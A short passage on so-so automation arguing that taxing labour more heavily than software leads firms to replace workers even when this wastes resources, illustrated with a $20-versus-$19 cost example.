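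None of these remedies prevents so-so automation, because a system can displace workers for little benefit even if it makes no mistakes. Taxes may encourage it. Suppose a firm pays $20 for a person to do a task, and $4 of that is employment tax. The work costs society $16. If the firm switches to $19 software with no equivalent tax, it saves $1, but society uses $3 more in resources for the same result. Taxing labour and software more evenly would remove that reason to switch, and firms could still buy software that does the task for $1.
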